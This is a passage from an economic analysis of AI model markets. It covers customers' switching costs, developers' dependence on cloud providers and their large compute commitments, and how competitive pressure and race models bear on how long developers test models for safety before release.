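Large firms outside OpenRouter almost certainly take longer to change models, because switching through a reseller requires little new approval. A bank that buys directly from a developer may have to approve a new company, check where its data will go and wait for a contract to end. Taboga adds that such customers need a supplier they can hold legally liable, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one. Five and a half weeks is therefore probably a minimum for these firms.

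Retirement limits how long customers can stay on one model version. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a version a median of 16 months after release, and Microsoft's cloud generally does so after 18 months. Customers rarely adopt a version on the day it is released, which may be why Verint sees a replacement cycle of about 12 months.

Surveys suggest that the delay comes more from changing supplier than from changing model. In Menlo's survey, the share of Anthropic's users on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83 to 16 percent within a month of Claude 4's release. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveyed 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. In *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a16z concluded that switching costs were rising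 and helped the suppliers that had signed companies up early.

That conclusion is plausible, but a16z has invested in OpenAI, the largest of those early suppliers. The firm also reported that many OpenAI customers were still using older models because they "work well enough". A customer that is content with its model may stay even if switching would cost nothing.

### Newer ties to one supplier

The 2025 edition of the a16z survey attributed rising switching costs to more complex AI workflows. These workflows depend on more than the model, and much of the rest is hard to move.

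Chat assistants remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user, so a user who switches would have to explain everything again. Taboga lists this history among the incumbents' advantages but does not estimate how many customers stay because of it. Only the developers can see whether users with a long history leave less often than similar users without one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about businesses that store documents and agents' memories with a model supplier. Exporting them costs money, so switching can become harder even as tokens become cheaper.

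Moving a conversation to another supplier partway through is also costly, because the customer loses the current supplier's discount on cached input. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports a test that sent the same history to a DeepSeek model that had cached it and to a Qwen model that had not. The request cost 13 times as much on the Qwen model with a 10,000-token history and 26 times as much with a 200,000-token history, although Qwen was 44 to 47 percent cheaper when neither model had cached the history. The customer pays this extra cost once per conversation, and can avoid it by finishing old conversations with the old supplier and starting new ones with the new one.

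Changing models is harder for companies that use coding agents built around one developer's models, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A company that adopts one sets the agent's permissions, writes instructions for it and connects it to the systems that test and release its software. Its programmers also learn how the agent behaves. To use a rival's model, the company may have to replace the agent as well, or lose features that work only with the original model.

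A committed-spending contract ties a customer to a provider for a fixed period, because the customer owes the rest of the minimum even if it leaves. Until the customer has used up that minimum, it pays nothing extra for the incumbent's tokens, so a rival can only compete for work beyond the commitment or wait for the contract to end. Klemperer counts airlines' frequent-flyer programmes as switching costs for a similar reason. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the market these contracts cover.

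### What makes moving easier

Resellers such as OpenRouter, and software such as LiteLLM that translates requests between suppliers, hide the differences between developers' APIs. Only 3 percent of the model changes in Kim's data were in code that already used one of these, and 94 percent required editing the program because it contained the model's name.

Kim concludes that a layer giving models a common interface makes the repair smaller, but the evidence is weak. Projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines, compared with 8 for projects without one. Larger projects may be more likely to have a layer, which would hide any saving. The layer did little to make projects move earlier, since 70 percent of the projects that had one still changed after the shutdown. A common interface also can't ensure that two models accept the same settings. Some replacement models rejected the old limit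 on answer length, so changing the model name alone did not repair the application.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data, removes some of the work of adapting agents. A company that has connected its customer database through MCP can use the same connection with another developer's model. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* notes that how users log in, choose a model and view the tool still differs between suppliers. Taboga counts a company's MCP set-up itself, with its passwords and access rules, as a switching cost.

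Some rivals handle the migration for the customer. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex can find a user's saved Claude Code sessions, convert them to its own format and offer to translate the settings. Two other tools, OpenCode and OpenHands, can read skills or plugins written for Claude Code. An entrant has good reason to build an importer, since it does the work once and every new customer benefits.

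AI may also reduce the cost of rewriting code. Kim found that 43 percent of the changes carried the signature of an AI coding assistant, although he draws no conclusion from this.

These tools mostly help with code, settings and history. Even if they removed all the work on prompts, tools and agents in the earlier example, the large buyer would still need 140 of its 200 days, nearly all for testing and approval. Automation could shorten the testing, but Verint found that people had to check the automatic tests too.

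## Dependence on cloud providers

A large company can avoid much of the work of approving a new supplier by buying models through the cloud provider it already uses. Its lawyers and security staff have already vetted the provider, its data are already stored there, and the models appear on the same bill. This ties customers to whichever models their provider sells. Model developers also depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing power, sales channels and investment, while competing with the models these companies build themselves.

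### Buying models from the cloud

Anthropic's customers have taken up this route quickly. Cloud marketplaces brought in 11 percent of its revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), which cites a Reuters story on the company's draft prospectus. The share was 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026).

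In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar that customers spent on Anthropic's Claude models through their clouds, or $351 million in total. Anthropic records this fee as a marketing cost, so it does not reduce the company's reported gross margin. If Anthropic earned its reported 40 percent gross margin on these sales, the fee left it 24 cents per dollar to pay for everything else, including new models. At that margin and fee, a developer that sold only through clouds would need about two thirds more revenue to recover the cost of a model than one that sold directly and had no selling costs. Direct sales require sales staff, so the real disadvantage is smaller.

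Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud providers as revenue. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Deducting a 16 percent fee from 48 percent of sales would lower the total by about 8 percent, so comparisons of the two companies' revenue are unreliable to at least that extent.

Committed spending gives customers a further reason to buy models from their cloud, because they can usually count at least some of that spending towards their minimum. Suppose a company has promised to spend $10 million this year and is on course to spend only $8 million. It can buy $2 million of Claude through that cloud at no extra cost, because it owes the money anyway. An equally good model that the cloud doesn't sell would add to the company's costs even at half the price. But the commitment also makes it easy to switch between models that the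 cloud sells. It hurts an entrant only if the entrant can't get its model listed, or if the customer would have fallen short of its minimum. Outsiders don't know how many customers fall short.

Clouds also charge customers for moving data out. According to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, worried in 2023 that these egress fees discourage switching. The fees matter much more for moving stored data than for using a model. If a cloud charges 9 cents per gigabyte, a company that moves a million gigabytes of records to another cloud pays $90,000. But a million tokens of English text take up only about five megabytes, so sending them to a model elsewhere costs about a twentieth of a cent, while the tokens themselves might cost $3. Egress fees therefore keep a customer's data, and the other software that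 uses it, in the same cloud, but they don't stop that software from calling an outside model.

The models a customer can buy through a cloud provider depend mostly on the developers' distribution deals. Claude is on all three large clouds, according to the research firm Sacra, but in 2025 a customer of Amazon's cloud who wanted Gemini had to open an account with Google. An entrant that releases its weights doesn't need a distribution deal, but it also can't charge for one.

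### Few customers leave their cloud

The most thorough evidence on cloud competition comes from Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority published the final decision of its *Cloud services market investigation* in July 2025. UK spending on cloud services totalled £10.5 billion in 2024, after growing by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of it, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* reports that Google has 5 to 10 percent, that fewer than 1 percent of customers change provider in a year, and that few use several clouds.

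The CMA blamed egress fees, incompatible interfaces, delays in sending data between clouds and a shortage of staff who know more than one system for making it hard to switch clouds or use several at once. It also objected to Microsoft's licences, which make Microsoft's software more expensive to run on rival clouds. It thought AI had not yet changed the cloud market much but would probably strengthen the leading providers.

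A 1 percent switching rate for cloud providers is very low, even compared with the low rate for model suppliers. In Menlo's survey, 11 percent of technical leaders had changed model supplier within a year. The two groups of customers are different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model bought through a cloud is much easier to replace than the cloud itself.

The switching rate may make the cloud market look more closed than it is, because it leaves out new work. At 30 percent growth, about £2.4 billion of the £10.5 billion spent in 2024 was new, and customers could have placed it with any provider without switching anything. Most customers probably stayed with their existing provider, since so few use several clouds. But a cloud company that wants to grow has far more to gain from new work than from persuading customers to move existing work.

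The CMA's cloud investigation changed little on its own. Its inquiry group recommended considering Microsoft and AWS for strategic market status, a legal label that lets the regulator impose rules of conduct on a firm. The CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments on cloud services and planned a status investigation of Microsoft's business software alone, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. In October 2026 it judged that AWS and Microsoft had cut their switching fees but had to do more, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the remaining barriers affect customers who want to switch clouds and those who want to use several. On the day of its October judgement, the CMA also proposed giving Microsoft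 strategic market status for its business software. It published the outcome of the consultation on its *Proposed decision* (2026) on December 2.

The European Union is relying more on law. Under its Data Act, a cloud provider may charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs the provider, and from January 12, 2027 it may not charge for the switch at all. Providers may still charge at cost when a customer uses two clouds and regularly moves data between them. The ban will therefore help a company that leaves AWS for Google more than one that stays with AWS and runs a few applications on Google's cloud.

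Some providers have already waived fees for customers who leave. Google gives them 60 days to complete the move, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. British customers don't automatically get the terms that EU law requires. IBM's at-cost rate, for example, does not apply to them.

In November 2025 the European Commission also opened inquiries into whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should come under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms. Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks* reports a final decision that they should. The two companies have six months to comply, and the Commission is still considering whether the cloud market needs further rules. None of these measures has been in force long enough to change the switching rate, which is the main figure to track over the next two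 or three years.

### What the clouds got for their investments

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. By January 2025, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what the cloud companies received in return.

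The cloud companies that invested in foundation model developers got shares in them and, in some cases, a part of their revenue. Some also got board seats or a right to be consulted, and some got exclusive or preferential treatment. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the FTC's staff call circular spending. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers, the investor risks only $1 billion in cash, plus the cost of running the servers. The developer gets computing at a discount, but can't spend the $3 billion with a cheaper supplier.

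Depending on the partnership, the cloud companies could also see a developer's finances, its customers' use of its models, and some of its intellectual property and development methods. Engineers from one partner could work inside the other, and the partners could design chips together. The FTC's staff noted that a cloud company could use what it learned to build competing models. They also worried that the partners might limit other developers' access to computing power, and that exclusivity and technical differences would make it hard for a developer to switch cloud providers.

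The staff kept the contracts confidential, so the report rarely shows which partnership had which term. They also said they had not done a formal economic analysis. The concerns are therefore about what the terms allow, and the report has no evidence that any cloud company had denied a rival computing. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further in the FTC's announcement, saying that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Two commissioners dissented in part. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) stressed AI's promise for innovation and growth.

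### Anthropic's commitments in late 2026

The FTC's information ends in September 2024, but Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments, published from October 2026, show how much the sums have grown since. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion of computing purchases it could not cancel. Mowshowitz put its total commitments at roughly $800 billion in October 2026, and the November 10 amendment raised them to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of the increase comes from counting leases as well as purchases. Half of the total is due before the end of 2030, and $70.7 billion is due in the year starting October 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

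The table lists the largest suppliers Anthropic names. The figures for the three clouds come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and those for SpaceX come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Total | Period | Per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Only after a serious breach by Google |
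| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $37 billion at full capacity | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic uses less than it promised Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. The three cloud providers account for 31 percent of its commitments, less than the usual picture of dependence on three companies would suggest. But Google also designs the chips used for much of the rest. Anthropic has agreed to buy a further $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that uses those chips, which it did not include in its November 2 total. Several firms, including Google, will supply this capacity. If Google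 supplied all of it, its share of the enlarged total would rise from 13 percent to about a quarter.

At full capacity, SpaceX would receive more from Anthropic each year than the three cloud providers' minimums combined, and its AI arm makes the rival Grok models. Either company can end the deal on short notice. This keeps the cost mostly recoverable for Anthropic, but it also means Anthropic could lose the capacity quickly. The value of a flexible contract to a developer therefore depends on whether it can find the same capacity elsewhere within three months.

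That capacity would be expensive. Anthropic's computing costs were 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 percent in the second. About half of the computing came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year ones, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

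The premium for short contracts weakens the threat of hit-and-run entry, even when an entrant has no sunk costs. In the earlier example, a firm serves an open-weight model at a cost of $3 per million tokens, of which $2 is rent. Suppose the firm has a long contract and renting by the month costs 40 percent more. An entrant that wants to be free to leave pays $2.80 in rent, so its cost is $3.80. The incumbent can charge up to $3.80 without attracting hit-and-run entry. If the entrant signs a long contract to get the lower rent, it can no longer leave cheaply.

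Long contracts also make it cheaper for an incumbent to retaliate. The incumbent in the example owes the rent whatever happens, so when it loses a customer it saves only its other costs, $1 per million tokens. It is therefore better off matching any price above $1 than leaving its servers idle, while the entrant loses money below $3.80. This illustrates Shepherd's objection to contestability. It applies only when the incumbent has spare capacity, and a developer that is buying half its computing at the more expensive short-term rate evidently has none. That could change quickly if demand slows before the capacity Anthropic has ordered arrives.

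Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers had about $10.8 billion left to pay under existing contracts at the end of June 2026. That is just over a cent for each dollar Anthropic now owes its suppliers. The company is trying to move businesses to multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in exchange for minimum spending. A developer's long commitments to suppliers therefore give it a reason to tie up its customers, which makes entry harder for others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans for demand near the bottom tenth of what it expects, so that it can still pay if growth disappoints.

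### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least six times as much on Amazon's cloud. "Circular spending" no longer describes the relationship well, because most of the money for Amazon's servers will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

The newer investments in Anthropic come with conditions on computing. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as the two companies reach agreed amounts of computing capacity. Google will provide up to $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in Anthropic's agreements with other computing suppliers. Zinner adds that Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older loans and can recover them by withholding money it owes Anthropic under other contracts.

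Amazon and Google have little formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent after the share offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares generally carry no votes, and a company set up by Anthropic's founders would hold 50.1 percent of the voting power. The contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent, but Amazon can waive the cap. The projected 14.7 percent suggests either that it has done so or that the cap is calculated differently.

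Cloud providers can influence Anthropic commercially without voting rights, for example by slowing a delivery of chips or promoting another model. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers might put their own computing needs first and might learn things about its business that help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The providers can see the prices and terms that Anthropic offers customers in their marketplaces. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were also collecting 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

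Anthropic has responded by spreading its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using software that it spent years building to move work between them. It has also begun leasing data centres that partners build and run for it alone, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. The chipmaker Broadcom will lend it up to $42 billion at 9 percent interest to pay chip rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). These arrangements reduce Anthropic's dependence on the clouds, but few newcomers could get them. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this variety gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller developer has, though he distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits.

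OpenAI started out much more dependent on one company. In 2025, close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, as did about 81 percent of what it spent on serving customers, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million as a customer, roughly $1 for every $55 it received from OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's payments may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, so 81 percent probably overstates how much of OpenAI's computing came from Microsoft.

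Microsoft and OpenAI announced looser terms in October 2025. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which left OpenAI free to use other suppliers, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Days later OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon.

### Sponsors or gatekeepers

Investment from cloud providers plausibly made Anthropic's entry possible. By January 2025 Amazon and Google had announced investments of $10.55 billion in the company, more than twice its revenue for the whole of 2025. Google has thus financed the developer whose models compete most directly with Gemini, and Microsoft now sells Claude alongside the models of OpenAI, in which it is a large shareholder. A company that wanted to keep newcomers out would be unlikely to do either. Cloud companies can profit from computing and commissions whichever model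 succeeds, so they have reason to sponsor several developers.

By late 2026, other investors mattered more to Anthropic. It has raised $141 billion, of which Amazon's $18 billion is about 13 percent. Anthropic's bargaining position has also improved because Amazon has come to depend on it. According to Sean, Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19 percent of the $578 billion of future business that AWS has under contract. OpenAI's terms also became looser as it grew.

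The case that cloud providers are gatekeepers is strongest for firms that have not yet entered the market, which are the firms contestability depends on. A newcomer has no revenue to bargain with. It must secure computing capacity years in advance, and established developers have already reserved much of what the providers are building. If it accepts investment from a provider, it may also have to accept exclusivity, as OpenAI did when it was small. Otherwise it must pay short-term prices or find a very rich backer such as Elon Musk.

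DeepSeek, which is backed by a hedge fund, and Moonshot, whose shareholders include Alibaba, show that developers can enter the market without the three big Western cloud providers. Both released their model weights, so they could reach customers without a distribution deal. Both still needed computing capacity, as Moonshot's pause in new subscriptions showed.

On balance, cloud backing allowed a few companies that could not fund themselves to join the self-funded frontier developers. It probably did little to make the market contestable, because the cloud providers chose whom to back. In Baumol's theory, the threat that keeps prices down comes from firms that can enter without anyone's permission.

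### Measuring the dependence

The measures below put numbers on both kinds of dependence, with the most recent data available for each.

| Measure | Latest figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leading closed-model developers that sell on more than one large cloud | 1 of 3 in 2025 (Anthropic, but not OpenAI or Google) | Omits open-weight models, which any cloud can host |
| Share of a developer's revenue that comes through cloud marketplaces | Anthropic: 48% in the first half of 2026 | Some of these customers would buy directly if they had to |
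| Largest supplier's share of a developer's computing | OpenAI: up to 81% in 2025 (Microsoft). Anthropic: about 13% of future commitments (Google) | One figure covers past payments and the other promises |
| Share of a developer that cloud companies own | Anthropic: 28.4% (Amazon and Google) | The shares generally have no votes, and Microsoft's stake is missing |
| Customers who change cloud in a year | Fewer than 1% in the UK | Omits new work placed with a second provider |
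| Price and waiting time for computing, partners against other developers | No public data | Partners may pay less because they buy more |

A high share of revenue from marketplaces is the most ambiguous of these. One listing can give an entrant access to thousands of companies that would never have approved it on its own, which lowers the cost of winning customers, but it also gives the cloud provider more leverage over the entrant later. To judge which effect is stronger, an analyst could check whether customers keep buying from a developer after it leaves a marketplace or after the cloud provider raises its fee. Neither has happened publicly to a leading developer.

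The evidence in the last row would best show whether the cloud providers control entry. If developers without a cloud investor paid the same price for the same quantity of chips and waited no longer for them, there would be much less reason to worry about gatekeepers. The FTC collected contracts from the cloud companies and their partners in 2024, but it did not order other developers to supply theirs. A second study could ask the cloud companies for every large computing contract from the past two years, including those with developers who are not partners, and compare prices and delivery dates for similar quantities.

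## How the threat of entry affects the incentive to spend on safety

A developer with a finished model has to decide how long to test it before release. Testing may show that the model helps with cyberattacks or deceives its users, but rivals keep releasing better models in the meantime. Delay is one form of safety spending, along with spending money and computing time on making models safer and removing functions that customers would like. The cost of delay is the easiest to estimate, because it can be roughly calculated from the data on turnover.

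### What six weeks of testing cost

Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's share of revenue on OpenRouter falls by about 0.07 log points a week. At that rate, the version keeps e^(−0.42), or 66 percent, of its share after six weeks, so a developer that holds back a new version for six weeks loses about a third of the current version's share.

This overstates the developer's loss, because between 14 percent and about a third of the lost share goes to its own newer versions. Leaving that part out cuts the six-week loss to between 24 and 30 percent. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that a leading developer that stopped releasing altogether would lose its position at a rate of 2.07 log points a year, or 0.04 a week, which makes the six-week loss 21 percent. A developer earning $10 billion a year would be taking in about $40 million a week less by the end of the delay. The loss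 across a whole business is probably smaller, since customers under contract leave more slowly.

### When to stop testing

Suppose a developer would earn a profit of *V* from a version if it released it now, and loses a fraction *d* of that with each week of waiting, because the version will face stronger rivals when it arrives. There is a risk *r* that the version causes a serious accident, which would cost the developer *L* in fines, damages and lost business. Each week of testing removes a fraction *h* of the remaining risk. Another week is worthwhile as long as *h* × *r* × *L* is greater than *d* × *V*, so the developer releases the version when the risk has fallen to

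*r* = (*d* × *V*) / (*h* × *L*)

In one example, a developer starts testing a model version worth $1 billion, with a 20 percent risk of an accident that would cost the developer $5 billion. Testing reduces the risk at a rate of 20 percent a week. Waiting reduces the version's value at a rate of 4 percent a week, the rate at which a developer that stopped releasing would lose market share. The first week of testing saves about $180 million in expected losses and costs about $40 million. The saving shrinks as the risk falls, and after ten weeks it no longer exceeds the cost of waiting, so the developer releases the version with a 2.7 percent risk remaining.

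All these numbers are invented except the 4 percent. The table changes the assumptions one row at a time.

| Change to the example | Weeks of testing | Risk at release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.7% |
| The version loses 7% of its value a week | 8 | 4.0% |
| The version's profit halves | 14 | 1.1% |
| The version's profit halves and an accident costs the developer three quarters less | 6 | 6.4% |
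| Customers leave after an accident, which doubles its cost | 14 | 1.1% |
| The developer pays for $100 billion of harm | 29 | 0.06% |
| Rivals wait too, so the version loses only 1% of its value a week | 16 | 0.9% |

Fast turnover clearly works against safety, because it makes every week of testing more expensive.

Thin margins can lead a developer to test for more or less time. A developer that earns less from a version also loses less by holding it back, so, all else equal, it would test for longer. But a developer with little future profit to lose also loses less from an accident. In a perfectly contestable market, *L* therefore consists mostly of fines, damages and investments the developer can't recover, and the developer in the table tests for only six weeks. Testing also needs staff and computers, which a company that barely breaks even may struggle to pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic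 have been able to spend investors' money instead, so this difficulty may not have affected them much yet.

An accident costs a developer more when its customers can easily leave. The large buyer in the earlier example would have to spend $200,000 to switch, so it would put up with more expected trouble before leaving than it would if switching costs were lower. This gives developers an incentive to prevent only the failures that customers notice and can trace to the model. A company will notice a coding agent that deletes its database, but perhaps not one that leaves a subtle security flaw in its code. Customers can also push developers to be less cautious, as some users of Claude Fable 5 did when they complained about its safety limits. CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, points out that customers' demand for safety may depend on how a company chooses to make money.

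No customer pays to prevent harm to outsiders. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may not be one of the developer's customers, and the other customers have no reason to pay more for a model that would have refused to help. This is equally true in monopolies and contestable markets. Outsiders are protected largely as a by-product of testing that the developer does for other reasons, so they also suffer when turnover makes testing more expensive.

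### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the classic model of a race that erodes safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

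Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x* / *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *x* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or, if that is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity therefore make everyone less careful. A higher *μ* makes them more careful, because skill then decides the race and skipping precautions gains little.

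If each team knows only its own skill *c*, it chooses *s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), so only weaker teams take risks. If everyone's skill is public, the best team wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* set to 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Range of skill, *μ* | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
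| 2 | Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | Their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |
| 10 | Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | Their own skill | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | Everyone's skill | 10% | 22% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding teams usually increases the risk of disaster. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner of a large field is then unlikely to be weak. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. When teams mind less about a rival winning, making skill public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

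AI developers are closest to the case of public skill, since independent organisations publish benchmark scores within days of a release. In that case the leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows, so a small gap between entrants and leaders is bad for safety even though it is a good sign for prices. But the model has a single race with one winner, whereas real developers share the market and release several versions a year, so they lose much less by falling behind in one round. On the other hand, the disaster in the model ruins the teams themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful that they would not have if it harmed only outsiders.

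### Rivals who share the disaster

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving a technology and can stop at any time. Improvement raises a firm's profit and lowers its rival's, but it also risks a disaster that ends all profits. Suppose another month of development would add 4 percent to the profit of a firm that is level with its rival, but only 1 percent to that of a firm far ahead, which already has most of the market. If the month carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, the firm far ahead stops and the level rivals continue. In general, two rivals take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that always wrongly believes its rival is about to stop.

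That upper limit depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain, because neither expects the other to stop in response. The firms also need to trust each other, because they always race to disaster when each thinks it fairly likely that its rival would never stop. With moderate trust, they might either race or stop at once, and faster detection can at first make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Quick and reliable information about who has stopped generally makes a race safer, although information about who is ahead can make it more dangerous.

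*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

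People in experiments also take risks to avoid falling behind. *To regulate or not* (2019) modelled safe developers as bearing a cost and moving more slowly than unsafe ones, who run a personal risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) repeatedly gave pairs of participants a similar choice, without telling them when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and brought a higher immediate payoff, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices, which also depended on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. The participants were playing a game as individuals, so a company with a board, lawyers and regulators might behave differently.

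### When safer models sell better

In all these models, safety only slows a developer down. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which safety also makes the product cheaper to use. One provider sells an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses money and its reputation suffers. More safety training makes such mistakes rarer.

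Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because part of what each one gains comes at its rivals' expense. In Tsoy's formulas, if accidents fall in inverse proportion to safety training and two agencies sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), each buys about 29 percent more training than it would if the two maximised their joint profit. But with five agencies in the same market, each has less profit at stake and buys about 20 percent less training than each of the two did.

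The provider has a weaker incentive to spend on safety because it has to bargain over fees and collects only part of the value that its safety work brings to all the agencies. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the token. The model has a single provider and leaves out catastrophic harm, so it is weak evidence about a race between frontier developers, but it does support the idea that competition improves the kind of safety that customers notice.

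Safety work that improves the product also changes how long a developer should test. If each week of testing made the version in the earlier example 2 percent more valuable, the developer would lose 2 percent instead of 4 for each week it waited, and it would test for 13 weeks instead of ten.

### A leader with time to spare

These models suggest that a dominant developer would be more careful. Zhang and colleagues offer some support for this by showing that a developer waits until its improvements are large enough to justify the fixed cost of a release, which includes evaluation, safety work and preparing to serve the model. Higher fixed costs lead to longer gaps between releases.

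They then simulate two developers that decide every month whether to release a version at the frontier. When a release costs 0.6 percent of the market's yearly revenue, each developer releases four times a year, or three times if the two form a cartel. When a release costs 4 percent, each releases 1.5 times a year, or 1.3 times in a cartel. Raising the cost of a release slows developers much more than removing competition does. It also makes each release a bigger step in capability, about 0.7 standard deviations instead of 0.27, which may make it harder to test.

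Slower releases are a loss by Zhang and colleagues' measure of welfare. They conclude that developers invest too little in capability. A developer that improves its model takes some profit from rivals, which is no gain to society, but it also gives customers benefits that it can't charge for. The profit taken from rivals is 74 percent of the value of those benefits, so society gains more from the improvement than the developer does. The calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. If the improvement's expected harm exceeded 26 percent of the value of the benefits the developer can't charge for, developers would be investing too much.

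Having time to test is also different from having a reason to. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, begin with a monopolist that can release a new technology now or test it first. If the present and the future count equally and tests catch a fraction *β* of unsafe technologies, and testing is informative enough to be worth considering, it releases untested whenever the risk is below

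*r* = 1 / (1 + *β* × *L*)

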